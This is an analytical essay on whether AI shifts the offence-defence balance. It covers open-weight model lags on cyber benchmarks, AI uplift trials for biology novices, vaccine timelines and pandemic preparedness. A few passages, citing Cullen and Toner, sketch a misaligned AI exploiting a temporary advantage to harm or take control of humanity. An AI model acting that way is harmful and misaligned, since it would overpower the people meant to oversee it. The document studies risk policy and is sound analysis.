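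Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security too, so a technology that makes attack or defence easier may not favour either side. In a follow-up, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, he adds that defenders adapt. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any effective countermeasure that cost less than losing the carrier.

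This argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which only the attacker improves. But it assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that defenders have time to introduce it. One reader objected that the theory doesn't show that such a countermeasure exists, and another that a large, rapid shift might leave defenders no chance to adapt.

In a comment on the original essay, finm suggests how speed alone could upset a balance that had been stable for decades. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to exploit a new flaw, and a defender needs eight days to write a patch and another eight for people to test and install it. The defender finishes four days before the attacker. If AI makes the attack and the patch-writing four times faster but testing and installation still take eight days, the attacker needs five days and the defender ten, so the attacker finishes first.

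Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that war deaths don't measure the balance. The balance usually describes how hard it is for one state to take territory from another, whereas deaths also depend on how often states fight and for how long. Strong defences can even increase deaths by prolonging a war, as they may have done in the First World War. Cullen suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, and he is 99% confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1%. But better administration might explain much of this growth, so territory is an imperfect measure too.

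His other main objection is that a temporary advantage can be enough to do lasting harm. Many states have conquered or wiped out their neighbours during a brief period of superiority, and the balance recovered too late to help the victims. He fears that a misaligned AI system could do the same to humanity. Such a system might not need to defend itself against its own weapons, because machines don't depend on biology as people do.

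Cullen also argued that the worst wars were becoming deadlier, but in May 2024 he wrote that Vasco Grilo had moved him significantly away from this argument. Grilo had pointed out that the peak death rate had risen from one century to the next three times since the 15th century and fallen twice, which is weak evidence of a trend.

The data on war deaths are therefore weak evidence on whether technology can favour attackers. Ben Stewart, in another comment on Tabarrok's essay, gives castles, the cannon that defeated them, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War as examples of technology that changed how hard it was to attack. The cyber evidence is more relevant, though another reader warns that the public knows little about how much offensive hacking goes on.

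### Is there one balance to measure?

This question is hard to answer partly because people use "the offence-defence balance" to mean several things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the risk of conflict, the extent of damage, how vulnerable a country is, and how difficult an attack is. It concludes that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way.

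Glaser and Kaufmann wrote their 1998 article partly to answer critics who said that the offence-defence balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. Their definition is narrower than many current uses of the term. It describes the balance in one conflict at one level of defence, so the balance can change whenever the defender spends more. A statement such as "biology is offence-dominant", by contrast, covers many possible conflicts.

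*You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a July 2026 essay from The Course Correct, develops this criticism with three imaginary countries. It would cost Countryland three times as much to seize half of Nationplace's territory as it would cost Nationplace to prevent it, a ratio of 3:1 in favour of defence. But if Nationplace were the attacker, it would pay only a sixth of what Countryland would need for defence, a ratio of 1:6. When either country might strike first, both ratios matter. The essay multiplies them to get a compound balance:

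3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below one suggests that the rivalry favours attack, even though attacking would be expensive for one of the two countries. If Nationplace spent $1 billion on either attack or defence, Countryland would have to spend $3 billion to attack or $6 billion to defend itself, so it might prefer to strike first.

However, a compound balance below one guarantees only that at least one country finds attacking cheaper than defending. For example, if attacking cost Nationplace $3 billion, defending still cost it $1 billion, and defending cost Countryland $18 billion, the ratios would be the same, but Nationplace would save money by defending instead of attacking.

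In one of the essay's examples, a defence makes a different attack more likely. Countryland fortifies its borders, which makes a land invasion by Nationplace six times harder relative to the cost of defence and raises the compound balance between them from 1:2 to 3:1. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons, which it has never used because it fears the disease would spread back to its own people. The new fortifications reduce that danger, so Stateground has less reason not to use the weapons.

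The example is rather contrived, because the fortifications would have to stop most travel between the two countries, and the author concedes that they might not. Still, fear of infecting one's own side does restrain the use of contagious weapons, so a measure that weakens this fear could do harm even if everyone calls it defensive.

In a model from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter attack. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, and worst when the balance is somewhere in between. If offence starts with a large advantage, a modest shift towards defence could therefore leave states worse off.

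### Lone attackers

Many of these complications disappear when the attacker is one person or a small hidden group. The Course Correct essay makes an exception for lone-wolf bioterrorism, where society is always the defender. There is no second ratio to multiply by, and an air filter or a vaccine will not frighten a lone attacker into striking first. The warning about provoking a different attack still applies in a weaker form, since someone who finds one method blocked may try another, much as Aum Shinrikyo put its effort into chemical weapons.

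The same facts weaken Tabarrok's case for optimism. Wei Dai pointed out in a comment that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon is not also a defender. Such a person has no territory to hold and may care little about the threat of retaliation. David Manheim concluded that if Tabarrok has correctly explained past stability, people should worry more about AI and biology, because the explanation doesn't apply there. Another commenter, gwern, added that history provides little evidence about weapons that are feasible but useless to anyone who wants to keep living on the same planet. Few actors have ever been able to build such weapons, so the fact that nobody has used one is weak evidence that nobody will.

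In software, defenders' greater resources can put them well ahead of a lone attacker, for example when they find 90% of the flaws and the attacker finds 10%. With a contagious pathogen, greater spending helps only if it pays for protection that is in place before an outbreak or arrives before the disease has spread widely. Stewart gives the improvised bomb, which is cheap to make and expensive to defend against, as an example of a weapon that favours the weaker side. Armies and police forces can usually afford this defence because each bomb does limited damage and they can change their methods before the next one.

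## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread?

A lone attacker can rarely develop a dangerous technology from scratch, and usually has to wait until one that a large organisation built becomes cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use that time to prepare. In AI, the wait may last only a few months, even though the best models cost more to build every year.

### Why one cost rises while another falls

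Developers reach the frontier largely by using more computing power than anyone has used before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

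Matching an older model's performance gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years (reported in Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $79,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The cost of DNA sequencing, a famous example of a falling price, fell only one-fourth as fast.

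Misuse depends on the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only a model that is good enough, and that threshold doesn't rise when a company releases a better one. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, therefore separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know how quickly AI is advancing has a frontier target, and can watch the few companies with the largest computing clusters. Preventing anyone from getting AI help with a biological weapon is a fixed-capability target, which requires the government to watch more people every year.

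Toner compares AI to an imagined version of nuclear technology in which bombs need less and less uranium as the technology improves. Inspectors could start by monitoring a few large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks AI has developed this way, although nuclear technology has not.

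Some people reply that the frontier still matters most, because defenders can use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But a better model doesn't protect a hospital until someone has used it to repair the hospital's software.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed indefinitely keeping terrorists from getting models they could misuse. She agrees that a single AI-assisted attack could be catastrophic and that society is unprepared, but she expects indefinite restriction to become more intrusive and less effective as costs fall. She would use the time for defences,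 many of which need no AI, such as stockpiles of protective equipment or help for the companies that run critical infrastructure.

She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to use limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, to delay when a capability becomes widely available. The other is to forecast the capability earlier, so that preparation can begin before any model has it. Suppose a capability will appear in a frontier model in January and in a downloadable one in July. Defenders then have six months to prepare. Delaying the downloadable model until October would give them nine months. A convincing forecast the previous October would also give them nine, if people acted on it, and the delay and forecast together would give them a year.

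Toner praises AI companies for running trials of how much their models help people with dangerous biological work, which improves forecasts. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. Her evidence included OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help.

Toner does not promise that a buffer will be long enough. If several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and a possible loss of control over AI, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Defenders could fail to keep up with even a single threat if the necessary changes prove too hard to make. Somebody might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The buffer would then end without any new release, and nobody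 could recall the models. Toner limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that tried to take control.

### How long the buffer lasts

The day anyone can download a comparable model is a convenient marker for the end of the buffer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for Epoch AI in October 2026, uses this marker. The strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity was then GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It performed about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which only their developers can run or modify.

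The estimate rests on an index that combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula, in which C is a model's capability, D is a test's difficulty, and α reflects how sharply scores on that test rise with capability:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 0.1, a model ten points stronger should score 73%. The researchers give each model the value of C that best fits its results, which lets them compare models that took different tests. GLM-5.3 has a C of 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

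Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of models. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, matched closed models released four months before it. It also got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it in a simulated network, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few such networks and none had active defenders.

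AISI also compared what two models cost to run on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28.

By December the lag had changed little, but anyone could download a stronger model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed Anthropic model on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's model dates from June, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November.

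For general ability the lag can be shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its parameters were released on November 4. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. The 64-day figure is the better guide to the buffer, since it measures the time from a closed model's public release to the release of a downloadable model that scored as high.

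Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out. That lag matters to American companies but hardly affects the buffer, because an attacker can download the Chinese model. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would have given the companies longer to prepare, but other defenders would have had the extra time only if the companies warned them.

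These lags also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some open-weight models may have been trained on the public questions, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, measured hacking tasks by how long they take a person. Since 2024, the length of task that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months. Open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind the leading models, so they could complete tasks roughly half as long.

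The largest downloadable models are hard to run at home because they need expensive servers. That obstacle does not last long either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for biology, where a short buffer could do the most harm, and AISI cautions against applying its cybersecurity results to other capabilities. The closest figure is in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which reports secondhand that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks. This figure is rough and covers only one model, so it does not establish how long defenders usually have.

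A buffer can end without immediate disaster. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, a model that some people had feared would be disastrous in criminals' hands. More than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. In October, a wave of critical software flaws came to light. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He added that finding a flaw is only one step towards doing harm.

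### Motive and ability

A capability also does no harm until someone wants to use it. Amodei argues that people able to kill on a large scale have rarely wanted to. Someone who could release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose. Exceptions are rare, such as Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by guiding beginners through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer with a faulty computer.

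A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that out of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the skill to carry out a mass killing and 1,000 have the desire. If skill and desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and it is lower if skilled people are less likely than others to want to kill. If AI then gives the skill to one adult in ten, including one in ten of those with the desire, the expected number rises to 100.

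The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few of those 100 might try. Using a disease requires patience and carries a risk of infection, and it doesn't suit someone with military fantasies or a particular enemy in mind. If only 1% of them went ahead, there would be one attempt.

Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and ideological terrorists are often willing to spend a long time on a plan, as the September 11 hijackers were. He thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk over millions of people and a few years.

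The objection is stronger if people who gain the skill from AI give up much more easily than those who acquired it through years of training. That seems plausible, because the discipline needed to earn a doctorate also helps people finish a long and frustrating project. But if even a small fraction persist, AI could greatly increase the number of attempts, and with it the chance that at least one succeeds.

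### Does AI help beginners in practice?

Amodei reports that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed AI might be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". These measurements come from a company assessing its own industry's products. How much such an increase matters depends on the initial likelihood, since tripling would raise a 20% chance of success to 60% but a 0.1% chance to only 0.3%.

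Controlled experiments have produced mixed results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use leading AI models, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

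So few people in either group finished that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. The researchers pooled the results of individual tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have hindered participants slightly or more than doubled their chances of success.

AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, and found that the AI group's answers were about four times as accurate. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts with only the internet. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

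The two results are compatible, since a person can answer a question correctly and still fail at the lab work. Aum Shinrikyo lacked hands-on knowledge, and the laboratory trial is the better test of whether AI can supply it. But the trial used models from mid-2025. Open-weight models have since overtaken those on general measures, and a trial with current models might come out differently. Results from volunteers working for a limited time may also be a poor guide to what a determined group could do if it kept trying for years.

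### What counts as keeping pace

A defence keeps pace if it is working, in the places that need it, by the time the capability it guards against becomes widely available. In terms of time:

time to develop + time to deploy ≤ warning before the capability appears + lag before it spreads

With a lag of six months and no earlier warning, a software repair that takes one month to write and four to install would be ready a month early. A building programme that takes three years would be two and a half years late. To finish on time, its organisers would have to start two and a half years before any frontier model had the capability, based on a forecast. They would also have to design for more than that one capability, because stronger models would appear during construction.

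The defence must also be strong enough to offset any increase in attempts and in their chance of success. If wide availability multiplies attempts by ten and AI triples each attacker's chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks rises thirtyfold. To prevent that rise, the defence has to cut each attacker's chance to a thirtieth of what it would be without the defence.

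## Can a vaccine or treatment arrive in time?

A company can repair a software flaw before any attacker uses it, but vaccine developers usually have to wait until somebody finds a new pathogen in a patient. They can therefore use an adaptation buffer only for preparation, such as researching related viruses, building factories and planning trials. The rest of the work happens while people are falling ill. COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than any before them, and an outbreak of a rare Ebola virus in 2026 tested whether the world has since become faster at producing vaccines.

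### From the first case to the last dose

The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) dates the first vaccine dose outside a clinical trial to 8 December 2020, 343 days later. The days in the table count from the report to WHO.

| Step | Time for COVID-19 | Main limit |
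|---|---|---|
| Detection | About a month from the first case to the report | Early cases look like familiar illnesses |
| Identification | Published genome on day 11 | Most tests find only the viruses they target |
| Design | 36 hours for Moderna's vaccine | Knowledge of related viruses |
| Trials | First volunteer on day 76, large trials of mRNA vaccines from day 209, British authorisation on day 337 | Enough volunteers have to fall ill |
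| Manufacture | First doses ready at authorisation, shortages through 2021 | Factories, materials and money |
| Distribution | From day 343, with global targets for the end of 2021 missed | Supply, transport and health workers |
| Uptake | Still incomplete after a year of vaccination | Trust |

The 2026 Ebola outbreak illustrates these limits. In May the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo ebolavirus, a relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic of 2014–2016. By 29 November the country had confirmed 12,366 cases, including 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

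It is unclear how long detection took. In *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, puts the delay between the first case and the report to WHO at less than two weeks. But a WHO official quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) said the virus had circulated for "a couple months" before laboratories identified it on 15 May. The first confirmed death was on 20 April, about 15 days before WHO received its first report, so CEPI's figure looks too short. Health workers had tested for a different Ebola virus and got negative results, and many of the symptoms resemble those of malaria.

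Once laboratories knew what to look for, testing rose from 30 samples a day to 3,000 within eight weeks, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved fast*. The Secretariat, which tracks progress towards faster countermeasures, thinks a test for several Ebola species would have caught the virus in the first sample.

Design was quick because scientists had spent more than a decade studying related viruses and already had vaccine platforms, which are standard designs that developers can adapt to a new target. Moderna's platform uses mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a piece of the virus. CEPI warns that the next threat may come from a family of viruses that researchers know less well.

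Trials took much longer. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the first volunteers received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it took in the West African epidemic. These early trials check safety and the immune response. A vaccine designed for this virus did not enter a trial to test whether it prevents disease until 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was about 209 days after the first report to WHO, no faster than for the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, though the researchers were working in a region with armed conflict.

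An efficacy trial is hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for enough people to fall ill before they can compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. If one unvaccinated volunteer in 1,000 falls ill each month, a trial with 15,000 unvaccinated volunteers would have 15 cases a month among them, and researchers who need 60 would have to wait four months. Doubling the number of volunteers would halve the wait, but designing the vaccine faster would not shorten it.

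Using an existing product can remove several of the other steps. Ervebo, a licensed vaccine against the West African virus, was already in a stockpile. WHO's advisers initially decided against prioritising it for the 2026 outbreak, then changed their minds in July after new data suggested it might give some protection. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission clock · Bundibugyo ebolavirus* (2026) records the release of 70,000 doses, including 20,000 for a trial that began in October. Nobody had to design or manufacture a new vaccine, but researchers still had to find out whether Ervebo worked.

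Treatments face similar delays, although they only have to reach the sick and their contacts. A trial of two antiviral treatments enrolled its 200th patient 14 weeks after the declaration, which the Secretariat calls the fastest launch and recruitment for any randomised trial of Ebola treatments. The trial had not yet shown that either treatment saves lives. At day 100 of the emergency, *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, from the European medical society ESCMID, described good supportive care as central because no vaccine or specific treatment had been shown to work against this virus.

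Manufacturers can make small quantities of vaccine very quickly. The Serum Institute of India needed 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. Supplying whole populations is harder. Watson and colleagues blame vaccine shortages for the missed COVID-19 targets, which were to vaccinate 20% or 40% of people by the end of 2021.

Even with plenty of doses, people might not get vaccinated. Lurie and Kelland, who both work for CEPI, say that disease surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC are too weak to support an effective rollout. CEPI's *Roadmap to accelerate access to Bundibugyo virus vaccines published* (2026) lists other possible obstacles, including slow regulators and disputes about who pays if a vaccine injures someone. It recommends working with communities during the trials, since people who distrust a vaccine may refuse it however quickly it arrives.

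### What a delay costs

Early in an outbreak, infections tend to grow by a constant factor in each period. If they double every d days, then after t days:

infections = starting infections × 2^(t ÷ d)

If infections double every 3 days, they double ten times in 30 days, which multiplies them by 1,024. If they double every 20 days, they double five times in 100 days and grow 32-fold, so an outbreak that starts with 100 infections would reach 3,200. By day 343, when the first COVID-19 vaccine was ready, it would reach about 14.5 million.

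A vaccine after 100 days would therefore make an enormous difference to the slower outbreak, but it would be too late for the faster one. If nothing slowed the faster outbreak, infections would grow from 100 to more than the world's population before day 80. In reality, it would slow as the virus ran short of people to infect and people changed their behaviour, but most people would still have caught the disease by day 100.

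Each day saved also makes more difference in a fast outbreak. Vaccinating ten days sooner would mean starting with 90% fewer infections if they double every 3 days, but only 29% fewer if they double every 20 days.

COVID-19 vaccines arrived late but still saved many lives. WHO had counted about 1.5 million deaths before the first dose, and the true number was higher because many deaths went unrecorded. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths across 185 countries and territories in the following year, with a plausible range of 13.7 to 15.9 million. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* uses a separate model and estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021.

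Such estimates depend on what people would have done without vaccines. If they would have stayed at home for longer, the vaccines prevented fewer deaths than a model that assumes unchanged behaviour implies. But the vaccines were still worth having unless the estimates are too high by a very large factor.

Many people died of COVID-19 after a vaccine existed but before they could get it. *Modelling the impact of delaying vaccination against SARS-CoV-2 assuming unlimited vaccine supply* (Amaku, Covas and colleagues, 2021) reports that COVID-19 had killed 3.8 million people by June 2021, and that poor purchase planning and distribution problems had hampered control.

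The model in *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* suggests that if Rio de Janeiro had started vaccinating 30 days earlier, it could have prevented about 31,700 deaths, or 45% of those that occurred after vaccination began. That is more than the 28,215 deaths recorded up to that point. Starting just ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster could have prevented about 15,100 deaths.

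### The 100 Days Mission

The G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission* (2021) describes a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a pandemic threat. G7 leaders welcomed the plan in June 2021. According to CEPI's *100 Days Mission*, a CEPI-supported modelling study by researchers at Imperial College found that meeting this goal for COVID-19 could have saved over 8 million more lives.

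The 100 days cover only part of the delay. They start when officials recognise a threat and end when a vaccine has emergency authorisation and is ready for production at scale. Suppose infections double every 20 days, a virus circulates for 60 days before anyone recognises it, and vaccinating enough people takes another 60 days after authorisation. Even if the mission meets its 100-day target, the whole delay is 220 days, and infections grow 2,048-fold, compared with 32-fold over 100 days.

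The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". Only three vaccine candidates for the diseases it tracks had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous assessment. Most of the systems for activating an emergency response had not been thoroughly tested.

The Ebola outbreak tested them four months later. On day 100, 25 August, two vaccines designed for the virus were in early trials, but no country had a licensed vaccine, an approved treatment or a test that worked at the bedside. In July, a CEPI staff member had called a vaccine within 100 days "unlikely" in an interview, *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, while describing the speed of the response as unprecedented. Lurie and Kelland concluded that the record pace had not been enough to change the course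 of the epidemic.

The case counts roughly match the slower of the two growth rates above. The Nation Thailand's *CEPI allocates about US$60 million for Bundibugyo Ebola vaccines*, which covers funding awarded around the end of May, reports 282 confirmed cases. CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026) reports more than 7,200 by 13 September. The total had doubled about every three weeks, though the huge increase in testing explains some of this growth. Over the next 11 weeks it grew by only about 70%, a doubling time of about 14 weeks.

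This slowdown came before any vaccine designed for the virus had entered efficacy testing, so such a vaccine cannot explain it. Public health measures, changes in behaviour and missed cases are possible reasons.

A vaccine will probably not meet the 100-day target unless regulators can authorise it without waiting for a full efficacy trial. They did something similar when they approved Moderna's updated COVID-19 vaccine nine weeks after the company changed the strain, because they already had extensive evidence about the original. For a new virus, they would need another reason to expect protection, such as a level of antibodies that reliably predicts it. CEPI acknowledges that scientists still cannot rapidly measure an immune response to Bundibugyo virus, and it is funding research on whether antibodies from older Ebola vaccines bind to the virus.

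Funding for this kind of preparation has been unreliable. The Secretariat found that worldwide research funding for vaccine platforms rose by 30% in the 2024 financial year, but funding for work on specific priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29%. In August 2025 BARDA, the American agency that funds medical countermeasures, ended 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million, probably the most the contracts could have paid. The United States had been the largest funder of vaccine platforms, so other countries would find it hard to replace the lost money.

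More recent funding decisions have gone the other way. CEPI (2026) announced in September that Norway had pledged $106 million and Britain up to $134 million towards its plan for 2027 to 2031. Together, the pledges come to at most $48 million a year. In August, CEPI had said it needed $128 million in emergency funding for the Ebola vaccines alone.

### Does biology favour the attacker?

Amodei argues that attackers have the advantage in biology, because pathogens spread by themselves while people have to organise their defences. He says much of the damage will come first unless the response is "lightning quick", which it rarely is. He supports research on rapid vaccines and thinks future technology might shift the balance towards defence. Until then, he expects measures that prevent an attack to matter most.

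The 2026 outbreak supports his view. More than 6,000 people died before anyone had shown that a vaccine worked, even though the virus belonged to a well-studied family and developers had usable platforms and experienced partners. The virus kept spreading while developers negotiated contracts, moved samples across borders and raised money. They would probably have taken longer with a less familiar pathogen.

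COVID-19 fits his argument less well. Based on Watson and colleagues' estimate, vaccines saved about nine lives in the year after the first dose for every death officially recorded before it. Most of the deaths the disease could have caused by the end of 2021 were therefore still preventable when the vaccine arrived.

But there was still time to prevent them partly because people had slowed the virus in other ways, which did great social and economic harm. The disease also killed only a small share of those it infected. If it had spread in the same way and been ten times as deadly, the official count would have reached about 15 million deaths before the first dose. People would no doubt have been more careful, but health services and food supplies would also have been under much greater strain.

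An organised response can sometimes contain a pathogen that spreads by itself. The Ebola outbreak in the DRC and Uganda was over in Uganda by August, though there was no licensed vaccine for the virus. Measures that require no knowledge of the pathogen, such as clean air and masks, can sometimes shrink an outbreak by pushing the reproduction number below one.

So Amodei's argument is strong against relying on a vaccine that developers begin after an outbreak starts, but weaker against biological defence as a whole. Both outbreaks were natural, however. Somebody trying to cause as many deaths as possible might start a worse one, which is a reason not to take too much comfort from COVID-19.

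### What AI can shorten

AI has mainly helped with the early, computer-based steps. The Secretariat's January report says AI is cutting development times "from years to months", but most of its examples concern research that comes long before a usable product. Software that predicts protein shapes has helped scientists map surface proteins across a whole family of viruses, which could guide vaccine design. Another tool, VISTA, identifies viruses that are more likely to jump between species, so researchers know which to watch.

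VaxSeer, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is one of the few examples with a quantified result. It predicts which strains a seasonal flu vaccine should target, and its choices outperformed WHO's in nine of ten flu seasons. The result is impressive, but it concerns a familiar virus with decades of data, and choosing a better strain makes a vaccine more effective without making it arrive sooner.

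Faster vaccine design would save little time in an emergency. Moderna designed its vaccine in 36 hours, less than half a percent of the 343 days before the first COVID-19 dose. If infections were doubling every 20 days, using AI to cut the design time to zero would have meant about 5% fewer infections by the time the vaccine arrived. Detecting the outbreak 30 days sooner would have meant about 65% fewer. AI that spots unusual patterns in hospital records or genetic samples could therefore be more valuable than AI that designs vaccines, if officials act on its warnings.

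Later steps depend on things that AI can do little to speed up. A vaccinated person's body needs time to build protection, and volunteers in a trial have to encounter the virus in ordinary life. Better forecasts could help researchers place trials where cases are about to rise, which is one purpose of three modelling projects that CEPI funded in September. AI may also reduce paperwork and find problems in a production line, but it can't supply missing factories, and using it may not help health workers gain the trust of a community that distrusts them.

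Preparing before an outbreak may save the most time. The Secretariat suggests using AI between outbreaks to build libraries of vaccine candidates for many families of viruses. A developer could then begin with a promising candidate and some laboratory data, as the makers of the Bundibugyo vaccines did to a limited extent. In the same report, it warns that almost one in four leading biological AI tools raises immediate concerns about misuse, so the tools that help defenders prepare could also help an attacker.

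OpenAI has a programme that tries to give defenders the advantage. In May 2026, the company announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would pay for selected developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-sciences research, and would offer the model to some government agencies and their partners. OpenAI checks applicants before giving them access. The first users included a company that screens DNA orders, two large American research laboratories, and CEPI, which could use the model in its work on the Ebola outbreak.

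A month later, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) set out a broader plan. The company wants to help vetted institutions develop countermeasures faster, notice outbreaks earlier, and improve diagnosis and emergency planning. It promises to measure both benefits and risks, and says its work should count as a success only if the world gets outcomes such as earlier warnings and more effective countermeasures. The plan acknowledges that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, manufacturing, clinics and trust.

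These are aims, and neither document reports a measured result, such as days saved on a vaccine or an outbreak detected sooner. The partners' statements describe plans or work in progress. The screening company was "excited to test" the model, one laboratory was examining how AI might help its scientists, and the other intended to add the model to its protein-engineering system.

CEPI's experience is the closest thing to an early test, because it gained access at the start of a major outbreak. Three months later, CEPI attributed the quick start of the first vaccine trials to existing platforms, earlier research on related viruses, and laboratories and manufacturers it had recruited in advance.

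## Can protections that work against any pathogen change the balance?

A mask or an air filter removes particles whatever they contain, so, unlike a vaccine, it can be ready years before an outbreak. This is the appeal of standing protection: defences that are in place before an attack and don't depend on knowing which threat will come. Most of these measures block only some infections, but that can be enough to stop an outbreak.

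### How much protection is enough?

Suppose each infected person infects three others, so the reproduction number is 3. One measure cuts transmission by 50%, and a second cuts what remains by 40%:

reproduction number = 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

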